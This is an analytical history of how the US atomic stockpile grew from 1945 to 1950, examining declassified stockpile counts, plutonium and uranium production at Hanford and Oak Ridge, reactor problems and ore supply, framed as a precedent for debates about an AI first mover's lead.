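# Growth of the US atomic stockpile, 1945 to 1950, and how long a first mover's monopoly lasts

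## The first atomic bombs and what it took to make one

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. The United States exploded the first one in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan that August. Two years later, the official American stockpile was 13 bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, ending a US monopoly of a little over four years. The United States spent much of that time in the production ramp, the period between a first working weapon and output large enough to matter in a war.

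Writers on artificial intelligence cite these years as a precedent for whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field. Experts and officials regularly draw the comparison, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. They disagree about what it teaches. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would amount to a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. A commenter on the essay objected that software, unlike bombs, does not take years to mass-produce once it is written.

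### Fissile material

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fissile material, which can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron (an uncharged particle found inside atoms) strikes a nucleus of this material, the nucleus splits into two fragments and releases energy and about two new neutrons. Those neutrons split more nuclei, and the number of splits grows very fast. The reaction continues only if enough material is close together, because in a small piece too many neutrons escape through the surface. Physicists call such a piece subcritical. The critical mass is the amount just large enough to sustain the reaction.

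Natural uranium will not work in a bomb. The useful isotope, uranium-235, makes up 0.7 per cent of it, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's short official history (Gosling 2010). (Isotopes are varieties of one element that differ in atomic weight.) Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself.

The wartime programme could get round this in two ways. It could enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235. Enrichment is hard because the two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions and differ only slightly in weight. It could also put natural uranium into a nuclear reactor, then called a pile, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Glenn Seaborg's group had discovered plutonium only in February 1941. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate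 the two, though the mixture that comes out of the reactor is dangerously radioactive. The programme could not be sure that either method would work in time, so it paid for both.

In the early years, the most urgent need was to produce nuclear explosive on a large scale, according to *Manhattan District History, Project Y, the Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961). There was little need for detailed work on the bomb itself until that problem was on its way to a solution. When the Army set up a bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, the design had to be ready by the time usable quantities of the explosive arrived.

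### The gun bomb and the implosion bomb

*A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2023) describes the gun as the simplest design. It fires one subcritical piece of fissile material down a barrel into another. Los Alamos first planned guns for both uranium and plutonium, but the gun would not work for plutonium because the reactor-made material contains some plutonium-240, whose nuclei split spontaneously and emit neutrons. These neutrons would have started the chain reaction while the two pieces were still coming together. On 17 July 1944 the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun and turned to implosion, in which ordinary explosives surround a subcritical mass of plutonium and compress it from all sides until the chain reaction can run. Implosion was much harder to get right, and in the summer of 1944 it seemed unlikely to succeed.

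The country had too little purified uranium-235 to rely on uranium bombs alone, so any bombs beyond the first few had to use plutonium. One uranium bomb used up all the uranium-235 collected by the summer of 1945, which is also one reason nobody tested the gun design with a full nuclear explosion before using it. In August 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the programme, had told the Army's chief of staff to expect one uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of that year.

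Both designs also wasted most of their fissile material. A chain reaction releases heat, which drives the material apart. Atomic Archive's *Designs of Two Bombs* explains that unless the pieces come together very rapidly, this happens before most of the fuel has reacted. Even in a bomb that works as intended, the expanding material soon lets too many neutrons escape, and the reaction stops with most of the nuclei unsplit. The gun design was the less efficient of the two. On a visit to Los Alamos in late 1943, the mathematician John von Neumann had pointed out that a strongly compressed charge would need less fissile material, so bombs could be ready earlier. A design that needed less plutonium would also allow more bombs to be made from the output of the same reactors.

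### One plutonium bomb, from the mine to the aircraft

Most of the ore came from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière controlled the Shinkolobwe mine, one of the purest uranium deposits in the world. When the project began, a warehouse on Staten Island in New York also happened to hold uranium already (National Park Service, *Staten Island Warehouse*). Chenoweth's review of uranium mining on the Colorado Plateau lists Shinkolobwe and Canada's Eldorado mine as the largest sources available in 1942. The Army originally sought about 1,500 tonnes of uranium oxide, but by the start of 1947 it had acquired some 9,100 tonnes. About 68 per cent of this came from the Congo, 13 per cent from the Colorado Plateau and 11 per cent from Canada (Wikipedia, *Manhattan Project feed materials program*).

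Factories then refined the uranium and made it into metal. Much of this was ordinary subcontracting. According to the Department of Energy's *Ohio and the Manhattan Project*, B&T Metals of Columbus made uranium rods and Baker Brothers of Toledo machined rods into slugs, the short pieces of fuel that go into a reactor. Each slug needed a sealed aluminium can, and many early cans failed their vacuum tests because of bad welds.

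The slugs went to Hanford, a site of nearly half a million acres on the Columbia River in Washington State, where the chemical company DuPont built three reactors. The design for each called for 200 tons of uranium, 1,200 tons of graphite and 75,000 gallons of cooling water a minute. The graphite slows the neutrons so that uranium-235 captures them more readily. Irradiated slugs dropped out of the reactor into a pool of water. Remote-controlled rail cars then took them to storage some miles away, where the slugs sat for several weeks while the worst of the radioactivity died down.

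The next step was to separate the plutonium chemically from the slugs, which were still almost entirely uranium, with a little plutonium and some intensely radioactive waste. The separation plants, which construction workers nicknamed Queen Marys, were concrete buildings 800 feet long and 80 feet high. Operators behind thick shielding ran the equipment by remote control and watched it through periscopes and on television monitors. Seaborg's chemists had first separated plutonium using microscopic samples, and Gosling puts the scale-up from laboratory to plant at about a billionfold.

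Hanford sent the plutonium to Los Alamos as a chemical compound. Chemists and metallurgists there turned it into metal and shaped it into a core, the piece of fissile material at the centre of a bomb. Plutonium is extremely toxic and changes form with temperature, and the laboratory worked out how to handle it only just before large quantities began to arrive in May 1945.

Even with first call on money and labour, the project took nearly two years to get from starting construction of the first Hanford reactor complex to the first bomb test. Construction began on 27 August 1943. Enrico Fermi, the physicist who had built the first experimental reactor, placed the first slug on 13 September 1944. After a reactor problem that autumn, the first irradiated slugs came out on Christmas Day, and Los Alamos received its first plutonium on 2 February 1945. The first test came in July, ten months after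 Fermi placed the first slug.

A core also needs an initiator, a small neutron source that starts the chain reaction. The early initiators used polonium, a radioactive element that decays within months, so stored bombs regularly needed new ones. The Monsanto Chemical Company made the polonium in Dayton, Ohio, partly in a playhouse on an estate owned by the project director's in-laws. The work contaminated the playhouse, which was demolished in 1950. At first the chemists extracted polonium from a Canadian refinery's lead residues. By June 1945 they had a more efficient method, irradiating bismuth in a reactor, according to the Department of Energy's *The Dayton Project, 1943-1945*. Oak Ridge did the irradiation at first and Hanford later took over, so the reactors making plutonium for the cores also had to make polonium for the initiators.

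The rest of the bomb was bulky and contained no fissile material, only the high explosive around the core, the electrical equipment that fired it, the fuses and the casing. The complete weapon, called Fat Man, was nearly 11 feet long and 5 feet across and weighed 10,800 pounds. The Army Air Forces carried it in a modified B-29 bomber, and a squadron had been practising with 5,500-pound dummy bombs since September 1944.

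The core and casing travelled separately and were put together shortly before use. For the July test, an army sedan took the plutonium core to the site on the 12th, and the other components set out just after midnight on the 13th. The team had the device assembled and on top of its 100-foot tower by 5 p.m. on the 15th. After the war the Army and its successors continued to store cores separately, and the early stockpile consisted of sets of parts rather than assembled bombs. Most of those parts were for the Mark 3, the hand-built Fat Man type that the United States produced until 1949.

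### Enriched uranium from Oak Ridge

Uranium for the gun bomb went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Army built three kinds of enrichment plant. The Army first treated them as alternatives, but by early 1945 engineers were running them together because no single plant performed well enough alone. The thermal diffusion plant and the gaseous diffusion plant (K-25), which pushed uranium as a gas through porous barriers, raised the uranium-235 content part of the way. The electromagnetic plant (Y-12) brought the uranium up to weapon grade, using large magnets to send uranium's two main isotopes along slightly different paths. Los Alamos then made the uranium into metal and shaped the pieces for the gun.

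By August 1945 the whole Oak Ridge complex had produced enough material for one bomb. Its K-25 plant cost $500 million and covered nearly 43 acres. The Y-12 plant needed almost 22,000 workers by the spring of 1945, and because copper was scarce, the Army borrowed nearly 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the plant's magnets. At the end of the war Oak Ridge was using a seventh of the country's electric power.

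### The three explosions of 1945 and the end of Army control

The United States set off three nuclear devices in 1945. The first, at the Trinity site in New Mexico, tested the implosion design.

| Date | Place | Design | Fissile material | Yield (tons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Trinity site, New Mexico | Implosion | Plutonium | 18,600 |
| 6 August | Hiroshima | Gun ("Little Boy") | Enriched uranium | 15,000 |
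| 9 August | Nagasaki | Implosion ("Fat Man") | Plutonium | 21,000 |

These yields come from Gosling. Los Alamos National Laboratory gives a higher figure for Trinity, around 21,000 tons. The Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 people at once, and the death toll had reached 140,000 by the end of the year. At Nagasaki, 40,000 people died at once, and the toll had reached 70,000 by January 1946.

The United States had no reserve of atomic bombs when it attacked Japan in August 1945. A third bomb, another of the plutonium type, was on its way, but President Truman held back the attack while the two governments exchanged surrender terms. According to Los Alamos, production of the materials for it was well under way when Japan formally surrendered on 2 September. Beyond that weapon, the United States ended the war with very few bombs, though it had factories and a proven design.

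The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 to run this work, and Groves commanded it from that September. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak and had spent roughly $2.2 billion on plants, towns and research by the end of the war. Groves stayed on afterwards. Los Alamos now had to produce a stockpile, with assembly at Sandia Base in Albuquerque, while Congress argued over who should own the programme. Groves wanted a strong military presence and military custody of the weapons, but he got neither. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave the programme to a five-member civilian board, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over on 1 January 1947. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the Commission's official history, describes what it took over as little more than the remnants of the military organisation and plants that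 had produced the first bombs.

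## What the declassified stockpile figures count

For decades, only a few officials knew how many bombs the AEC had inherited or how many it later made. Historians now use figures from a 1990s Department of Energy fact sheet, *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. For each year from 1945, it lists the number of weapons in the stockpile, the number built, the number retired and the stockpile's total explosive power in megatons (millions of tons of TNT). Dividing that power by the number of weapons in the stockpile gives the average yield, shown here in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT).

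| Year | Total | Builds | Retirements | Megatons | Average yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0.18 | 20 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 0.26 | 20 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 6 | 1.25 | 25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 3 | 4.19 | 25 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 135 | 9.53 | 32 |
| 1951 | 438 | 284 | 145 | 35.25 | 80 |
| 1952 | 841 | 644 | 241 | 49.95 | 59 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 345 | 17 | 72.80 | 62 |

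Each year's total equals the previous year's total plus builds minus retirements. For 1948 that is 13 + 43 − 6 = 50, and for 1950 it is 170 + 264 − 135 = 299. The figures balance this way for every year up to 1961, the last year for which the department gave a total.

The department warned that its build figures cover only weapon types that had completely left service. The builds for the 1940s still look complete, because the three columns add up and probably would not if a type were missing from those years. The match between columns is weaker evidence that the counts are right, because someone may have worked out one column from the other two. The department also said that it might revise the quantities.

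These figures count a weapon as retired when it left the stockpile for conversion, modification or dismantling, and its fissile material could be reused. *Nuclear Weapons Databook* (Cochran, Arkin and Hoenig, 1984) reports that the United States reused material from retired weapons in new ones. Adding up the builds therefore counts some plutonium twice. This problem first becomes serious in 1950, when newer bombs were replacing old ones and retirements rose from 3 to 135. Builds more than doubled that year, from 123 to 264, but the stockpile grew by only 129, compared with 120 the year before.

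### Cores and sets of parts

The early totals are counts of cores. Declassified figures for the first four years list cores separately from the sets of non-nuclear parts that went around them:

| Fiscal year | Cores | Sets of non-nuclear parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 | 29 |
| 1948 | 50 | 55 |

The official totals match the number of cores in every case. In 1947 the country had 16 sets of bomb parts without cores. All the cores were for implosion bombs, so two of the 55 sets in 1948, which were for gun bombs like the one dropped on Hiroshima, had no uranium cores.

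Cochran and colleagues explain that keeping the cores apart from the more numerous casings conserved fissile material and gave the government a means of control. A count of cores is a good measure of how much fissile material the country had turned into bomb parts, but a poor measure of how many bombs a crew could have assembled at short notice. When the AEC reported to Truman in April 1947, it probably had enough parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled.

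### The date of each count

The component figures are listed by US government fiscal year, which then ended on 30 June. Norris, Cochran and Arkin give matching dates in *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, with nine bombs by 30 June 1946 and 13 by 30 June 1947. The figure of 50 should therefore be for 30 June 1948.

The evidence for the next two years is less direct. The Department of Energy's table labels its rows only by year, but the chart in the Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) plots the whole series from 1945 by fiscal year, as does Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010). If the figures are for fiscal years, there were 170 bombs on 30 June 1949 and 299 on 30 June 1950.

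Anyone working from the modern documents could easily date every 1940s count three months too late. The fiscal year now ends on 30 September, and the *Declassification Determination* behind the 2010 release, which carries the name of the official Steve Henry, refers to the stockpile's size on that date "for each year" through 2009.

The 1945 figure of two bombs does not fit the pattern. The first test was still 16 days away on 30 June 1945, so there cannot have been two finished bombs in store. The figure also cannot refer to the two bombs dropped on Japan, because one of those was a gun bomb and the count includes only implosion cores. In addition, the two bombs counted in 1945 are still in the total a year later, when seven more bring it to nine. Most likely they were two implosion bombs on hand at some point after the Japanese surrender, perhaps at the end of the calendar year. The exact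 date is uncertain, so conclusions should not depend heavily on it.

The mid-year date matters for the later counts. The Soviet test of 29 August 1949 came two months after the count of 170. If the United States added bombs at a steady rate over the following year, it had about 190 on the day of the test. The count of 299 falls five days after the Korean War began on 25 June 1950, so the expansion that followed the outbreak cannot explain it.

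### Bombs that exploded

The table lists no retirements before 1948, although the United States had exploded five nuclear devices by then. It exploded three in 1945 and two in July 1946, during the Operation Crossroads tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The two Crossroads explosions belong in the 1947 row by the fiscal calendar.

Exploding a bomb does not fit the Department of Energy's definition of retirement, so the bombs used at Bikini would not appear as retirements. They may never have entered the stockpile, in which case they would not appear as builds either. Or they may have come out of the stockpile and been subtracted from the year's builds. Norris and colleagues include at least nine bombs stockpiled by mid-1946 among the 13 in the mid-1947 stockpile, which suggests that the nine never included the Bikini bombs.

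In either case, the builds column understates production. The country started with two bombs, exploded two, and had 13 in mid-1947, so it must have made 13 over the two years, but the table shows 11. If the Bikini bombs stayed outside the stockpile, output was nine in fiscal 1946 and four in fiscal 1947, a steeper fall than the published drop from seven to four.

The same question applies to Operation Sandstone, a series of three test explosions in April and May 1948. The table shows six retirements for that year, but by the department's definition they should not include the three exploded devices. Three devices would also affect a count of 43 builds much less than two would affect a count of four.

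### Fast growth from a very small start

The stockpile grew from 2 bombs to 13 in two years, doubling about every nine months on average. It then grew to 299 over the next three years, doubling about every eight months. The average doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁), where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of bombs at the start and end of a period of t months.

These averages include a period of much slower growth. The nine-month doubling time depends heavily on the count of two bombs for 1945, and if that count really dates from December, the doubling time falls below seven months. The counts for mid-1946 and mid-1947 have firmer dates, and between them the stockpile grew only from 9 to 13, a rate at which it would have taken nearly two years to double. It then almost quadrupled in the year to mid-1948, more than tripled in the year after that, and rose by about three-quarters in the year to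 mid-1950.

The growth percentages can mislead because the stockpile started so small. The 44 per cent increase in fiscal 1947 was only four bombs. Even the 299 bombs of 1950 were less than 1 per cent of the peak stockpile, which the Department of Defense puts at 31,255 warheads in 1967.

Between 1947 and 1950 the number of bombs rose 23-fold, but their total explosive power rose about 37-fold because the average yield went up from 20 to 32 kilotons. The average of exactly 20 in each of the first three years looks like a standard value assigned to every bomb, since Gosling puts one of the two implosion explosions of 1945 above 20 kilotons and the other below.

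### Why some reference works give higher numbers

Many readers will see a different set of figures for 1945 to 1950: 6, 11, 32, 110, 235 and 369. These appear in Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, a standard reference work, and in the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, last revised in November 2002 by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group with a long-running nuclear research programme. They differ widely from the official figures, and the one for 1948 is more than twice as high.

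Counting sets of parts instead of cores does not explain the higher series. Its figure for 1947 is 32, close to the 29 sets on hand, but its figure for 1948 is 110, when there were 55 sets.

The arithmetic points to a simpler explanation:

| Year | Official total | Official total, next year | Halfway point | Rival figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
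| 1947 | 13 | 50 | 31.5 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 170 | 110 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 299 | 234.5 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 438 | 368.5 | 369 |

For all 16 years from 1945 to 1960, each rival figure is the average of two neighbouring official totals, rounded up where necessary. The pattern ends in 1961, when the calculation would have needed the official total for 1962, which the government did not release until 2010. The NRDC table is also headed "End Year". The compilers seem to have treated the official totals as mid-year counts and averaged them to estimate the stockpile on each 31 December. This is an inference from the numbers, but 16 consecutive matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

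So the two series hardly conflict. The rival series gives some support to the 30 June dating, because whoever compiled it evidently also read the official totals for 1949 and 1950 as mid-year figures. It is less reliable than the official series because it assumes the stockpile grew evenly between counts. Its figure of six bombs for the end of 1945 is especially weak, as it assumes there were two that June. Anyone who uses 235 for the American stockpile when the Soviet Union tested its bomb is using an estimate for four months later.

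Independent estimates existed, but for the early years they could be far off. In the mid-1980s, Norris and colleagues put the stockpile at 700 by 1950, more than twice the official figure released later. Their estimate of the peak, just under 32,000 in 1967, was much more accurate. Their numbers for 1946 and 1947 were also right, but the government had already made those public.

### Who was allowed to know

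In July 1947 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1947) told the leaders of Congress that it could not cover several important parts of its work in a public report. It instead discussed them with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, senators and representatives whom Congress had authorised to receive information on all the Commission's work.

That authority did not mean the committee's members knew the number. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, principal author of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, had sat on the committee since it began and had just become its chairman when he told the Economic Club of Detroit on 31 January 1949, "I do not myself know how many bombs we possess". He also did not know how fast the country was making new ones. He said that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior military men and a few others had this information. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.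 Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* describes the speech.

McMahon, the senator in charge of overseeing the programme, asked his audience whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The official counts before and after the speech are 50 and 170, so if production was steady the answer was around 120. McMahon could not have said whether output was fast or slow. He called the secrecy unprecedented in peacetime but had not decided whether the government should publish the figure. A researcher, Michael Ravnitzky, later obtained the text of the speech from McMahon's FBI file.

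Secrecy also limited Hewlett and Duncan's 1972 history. They had complete access to the Commission's files but had to leave out specific weapon numbers. They warned that their account of the arguments over how many bombs the military needed therefore lacked the figures for a full evaluation. Anyone using that history to judge whether production met demand also needs numbers released later.

### How the figures came out

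The government released the early figures piecemeal. In 1976 it declassified the number of non-nuclear sets for 1947 and 1948, and by 1981 it had cleared the totals for 1945 to 1948. In 1982 the State Department released a memorandum containing those totals. Cochran and colleagues say it did so partly to rebut reports of a nuclear build-up. That May, the historian David Alan Rosenberg published an article on the stockpile from 1945 to 1950 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

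The totals for 1949 onwards were not released for another decade. In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) credits Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary with releasing them in 1993, and the Pentagon dates the release to December of that year. The Department of Energy's fact sheet contains data up to April 1994, so it must have been written slightly later. Its totals stop at 1961 because some weapon types introduced from 1962 onwards were still in service, and the department would not publish a total that included them.

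On 3 May 2010 the Pentagon published stockpile figures for 1962 to 2009 and referred readers to the Department of Energy's release for earlier years. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called the disclosure historic because estimates of the arsenal's current size had until then been more or less informed guesswork.

Since then, the government has alternately published and withheld the size of the current stockpile. Stockpile numbers are Formerly Restricted Data, a legal category that is still classified despite its name, and the energy and defence departments decide together what to release. In 2019 they declined to publish the latest total and gave no reason, according to InDaily's *US nuclear warhead tally a state secret under Trump* (2019). The Biden administration reversed that policy in its first year, then went back to withholding the numbers. The War Zone's *Current American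 Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed* reports that the government denied requests for the 2021, 2022 and 2023 figures before the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the warheads, declassified them.

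## Making plutonium and enriched uranium, 1945 to 1948

The amount of fissile material on hand, divided by the amount in each core, set the maximum number of cores in the stockpile. Anyone who knew how much plutonium and enriched uranium the country was making could therefore work out the most bombs it could have, and the government guarded these figures even more closely than its other atomic secrets.

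The Army recorded its plutonium and enriched uranium output in top-secret appendices to its history of the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein (2025), in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, pieced the figures together from copies that officials had censored differently. The uranium graph was released on microfilm in 1977. The Department of Energy blanked out the plutonium graph in 2014, but Wellerstein found two barely legible copies from a 1991 release in a Hanford database. The scans had lost their labels, so Wellerstein inferred which curve showed kilograms of plutonium and measured its height by counting pixels.

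The result agrees fairly well with other records. A Hanford document puts plutonium shipments in the first four months of 1947 at 36 kilograms, and the curve gives 33. In 1945 the curve runs about ten days ahead of the Los Alamos record of plutonium received, roughly the time Hanford needed to pack a week's output and truck it to New Mexico. The Department of Energy itself acknowledged in *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012) that it was still uncertain how much plutonium the country had made, especially before 1970.

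### From kilograms to cores

A core of the type used at Nagasaki held about 6.2 kilograms of plutonium. Dividing Wellerstein's figures by that weight gives the number of cores that Hanford's output could have supplied:

| Period | Plutonium separated (kg) | Average per month (kg) | Equivalent in cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 1945 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| July to December 1945 | 88.3 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
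| January to June 1946 | 96.7 | 16.1 | 15.6 |
| July to December 1946 | 70.4 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| January to April 1947 | 32.9 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Total | 302.0 | | 48.7 |

Hanford separated about 167 kilograms of plutonium in calendar year 1946. At 6.2 kilograms per core, that was enough for about 27 cores, if none was wasted or put to other uses.

The official stockpile was much smaller than these figures allow. By the end of June 1946, Hanford had separated enough plutonium for 32 cores. Trinity and Nagasaki had used two, leaving enough for 30, but the official count was nine. By the end of April 1947, after two more plutonium explosions at Bikini, the remaining material was enough for about 45 cores. The official count two months later was 13. Misreading the graph can't explain a gap that wide, because the curve is within about a fifth of the independent records.

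So a shortage of plutonium cannot by itself explain why the country had only nine bombs in 1946 or 13 in 1947. Some plutonium went to research, and some was always being processed. Los Alamos was still purifying the metal in inadequate temporary facilities, according to Hewlett and Duncan. In March 1947 the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, also reported a lack of critical weapon parts. It is unclear how much each of these factors limited the number of bombs.

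The rate of plutonium production mattered more for what the country could build next. In early 1947 Hanford was shipping nine kilograms a month, enough for about 17 cores a year. The United States added 123 weapons to the stockpile in fiscal 1949. At the early 1947 rate, and with the same core design, the plutonium for those weapons would have taken seven years to produce. Whatever work was done on casings or assembly, the country could not have built an arsenal of hundreds within a few years unless Hanford made more plutonium or each bomb used less of it.

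### The swelling reactors

The core of each Hanford reactor was a large block of graphite with aluminium tubes running through it. The tubes held the uranium slugs and carried cooling water. Operators loaded and unloaded the reactors much as they did X-10, the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge. There, according to OSTI's *Reactor Operations*, a history from the Department of Energy's technical information office, they pushed fresh slugs in at the front and the irradiated ones fell out at the back. This method works only if the channels stay reasonably straight.

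Sustained operation in 1945 made the graphite expand, which bent the tubes. According to the Manhattan District's (1946) history of operations at Hanford, the expansion also stretched the tubes, tilted the thick radiation shields around the reactor and opened their joints. It bowed the sleeves that guided the control rods, which operators used to regulate or stop the reaction. By the summer of 1947 corrosion of the tubes seemed to be speeding up as well, and at least one leak had let cooling water into the graphite.

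The Army responded by saving one reactor for later. It shut down B, the oldest, on 19 March 1946 and by 6 May had it ready for stand-by. According to the Manhattan District's history, if all three reactors kept running, they might all reach the end of their lives at the same time. The Army kept D and F running at reduced power to make them last longer.

Losing all three reactors would have stopped the supply of new plutonium. A long shutdown would also have eventually left existing bombs unusable, because Hanford made the short-lived polonium for their initiators. The AEC therefore needed at least one reactor running at all times, and could not run them all hard to stockpile plutonium and leave replacements until later.

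Plutonium output fell some months after the B reactor closed. It peaked at about 21 kilograms in November 1945, stayed between 13 and 17 kilograms a month from February to August 1946, and dropped below 10 in September. The delay probably arose because Hanford waited at least two months after taking slugs out of a reactor before dissolving them in the separation plants. It had lengthened this wait from 35 days to 60 in 1945.

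Hewlett and Duncan write that by March 1947 plutonium production was a fraction of its wartime rate, but the size of that fraction depends on the month used for comparison. Hanford separated about nine kilograms that March. It had separated 12.6 kilograms in August 1945, when the fighting ended, and considerably less in each earlier month. Output in autumn 1945 is probably a fairer measure of the reactors' wartime capacity, because many of the slugs processed in October had been in the reactors that summer. By March 1947, output had fallen by more than half from its November 1945 peak.

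People who knew the reactors well disagreed about how serious the danger was. Walter Williams, the AEC's director of production, believed the swelling might disable all three within a few years and wanted replacements built quickly. Admiral William Parsons, a veteran of the wartime project who sat on the Military Liaison Committee, the armed services' link to the AEC, was less alarmed after visiting Hanford in the summer of 1947. He found that the reactors were more likely to shut down gradually as maintenance problems built up than to fail without warning. There was even some reason to think they could run indefinitely, and repairs that autumn went well enough to support this view.

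The reactors lasted far longer than Williams feared. The Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions* shows that F ran until 1965, D until 1967 and B until 1968. By the early 1960s each was operating at more than eight times its design power of 250 megawatts. The caution of 1946 was still reasonable, because the engineers did not yet know how to control the swelling. Hanford Works' *Four years at Hanford* (1951) attributes later gains partly to annealing (heating the graphite to undo the damage) and to slugs that held up better under irradiation. By the end of 1950 Hanford was making plutonium at three times the 1946 rate with only 67 per cent more reactor capacity, so much of the increase came from improvements of this kind. The first additional reactor did not start until October 1949.

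### Uranium in the waste tanks

Hanford's separation plants recovered plutonium but wasted uranium. They used the bismuth phosphate process, in which workers dissolved the irradiated slugs and then made the plutonium settle out of the solution as a solid. The uranium went into underground tanks with the radioactive waste. This was acceptable during the war because the method was simple and it worked. But by 1947 the AEC was short of uranium, and the process was making most of its supply unusable.

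According to the National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium*, the designers of Hanford's T Plant expected it to extract about 250 grams of plutonium a day from one ton of irradiated uranium. At that rate a 6.2-kilogram core required about 25 tons of uranium, nearly all of which ended up in the waste tanks. Towards the end of 1946 the tanks were running out of room, so Hanford diverted waste from one area to empty tanks in another as an emergency measure and invited bids for a new group of tanks.

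The planned replacement, a process called Redox, would recover the uranium as well as the plutonium. It relied on solvent extraction, which uses two liquids that do not mix, like oil and water. Shaking them together moves a substance into the liquid in which it dissolves much more readily, and chemists can then draw that liquid off, leaving the unwanted material behind. In Redox, a watery solution of the dissolved slugs would flow through a tall column in one direction while an organic solvent flowed in the other, picking up uranium and plutonium. Chemists favoured hexone as the solvent. They had done similar separations in small glass columns during the war, but nobody had built a plant that could do them by remote control with intensely radioactive material.

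The work went slowly, partly because no one was in charge of it. In 1947 a group at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago was using columns an inch across, while General Electric, which had taken over Hanford from DuPont in September 1946, planned to use three-inch columns there. General Electric's laboratory in Schenectady, New York, was preparing to study the chemistry of hexone. Oak Ridge's Clinton Laboratories was considering a related process for a different kind of reactor fuel, and the Standard Oil Development Company was investigating mechanical mixing tanks that might replace the columns. Admiral Solberg, another member of the Military Liaison Committee, toured Hanford in August and complained that each group seemed to be defining the problem in its own way.

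At a meeting on 23 September 1947, General Groves asked why the AEC had let Redox drift, and Williams replied that it had drifted under the Army. Williams thought a plant would take three years, and Groves pointed out that this had been long enough for the entire Manhattan Project.

Both had a case. Groves considered Redox ready for engineering development in the summer of 1946, and the Manhattan District's history records that the process looked very feasible and that a group formed in August 1946 to develop it further. But Hewlett and Duncan report that the Army had been reluctant to pay for research clearly meant for after the war. In August 1946, the next step was still a demonstration unit with four glass columns.

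The AEC's General Advisory Committee, a group of leading scientists under Oppenheimer, had already ranked Redox second only to weapons work at Los Alamos in March 1947. It put new reactors slightly lower, and prolonging the life of the old ones lower still. Despite this priority, the laboratories were still following separate courses at the end of the year, and the Kellex Corporation had agreed to build a pilot plant and a full-sized one before anyone had settled the basic process.

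### Ore from one mine

The waste mattered more because uranium was hard to replace. In March 1947 Wilbur Kelley, who ran the AEC's raw materials office in New York, expected to receive 3,125 tons of uranium oxide in the year ending 1 April 1948. Most of it would still come from Shinkolobwe, and virtually all would go into production as soon as it arrived.

John Gustafson, a mining engineer, became the AEC's first director of raw materials that autumn. He was shocked to find that an investment approaching $5 billion depended on one mine deep in the Congo and a small one in northern Canada. At Shinkolobwe, the Congo mine, miners had already exhausted the richer veins, and the operators were pumping out as much as 30,000 gallons of water a day to keep working at lower levels. The Canadian mine, near Great Bear Lake, could operate for only part of the year.

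Gustafson could do little to get more ore quickly. The United States shared Congo ore with Britain and Canada through the Combined Development Trust, so asking for a larger share meant negotiating with the British as well as the Belgians. South African gold mines could supply uranium as a by-product, but the State Department advised against a direct approach until the South African leader Jan Smuts returned from a visit to London. The United States had no proven reserves of its own. Groves had used foreign ore to conserve any domestic ore. Gustafson was also unsure whether the Atomic Energy Act allowed contracts with private prospectors. The AEC bought or reopened several mills on the Colorado Plateau and planned to offer incentives to miners in the spring of 1948, but it expected results to take several years.

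Hanford's immediate problem in 1947 was the condition of its reactors, and a rough calculation suggests that ore supply did not limit plutonium output that year. Uranium oxide is about 85 per cent uranium by weight, so the expected supply of 3,125 tons contained about 2,650 tons of uranium. At T Plant's design figure of 250 grams of plutonium per ton of uranium, a year's output at the early-1947 rate would have used about 430 tons, or roughly a sixth of that supply. The actual margin was narrower, because Oak Ridge also needed uranium and the factories that processed it had to keep working stocks.

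The ore shortage had a greater effect on plans to expand. In September 1947 Groves told the commissioners that having ten times as many weapons would be desirable, but that they had to consider how much raw material the existing plants would waste in making them. He suggested keeping weapon requirements to a minimum until Redox and other new processes could make better use of the ore. Anyone who accepted this argument had a reason to produce less than the plants could make.

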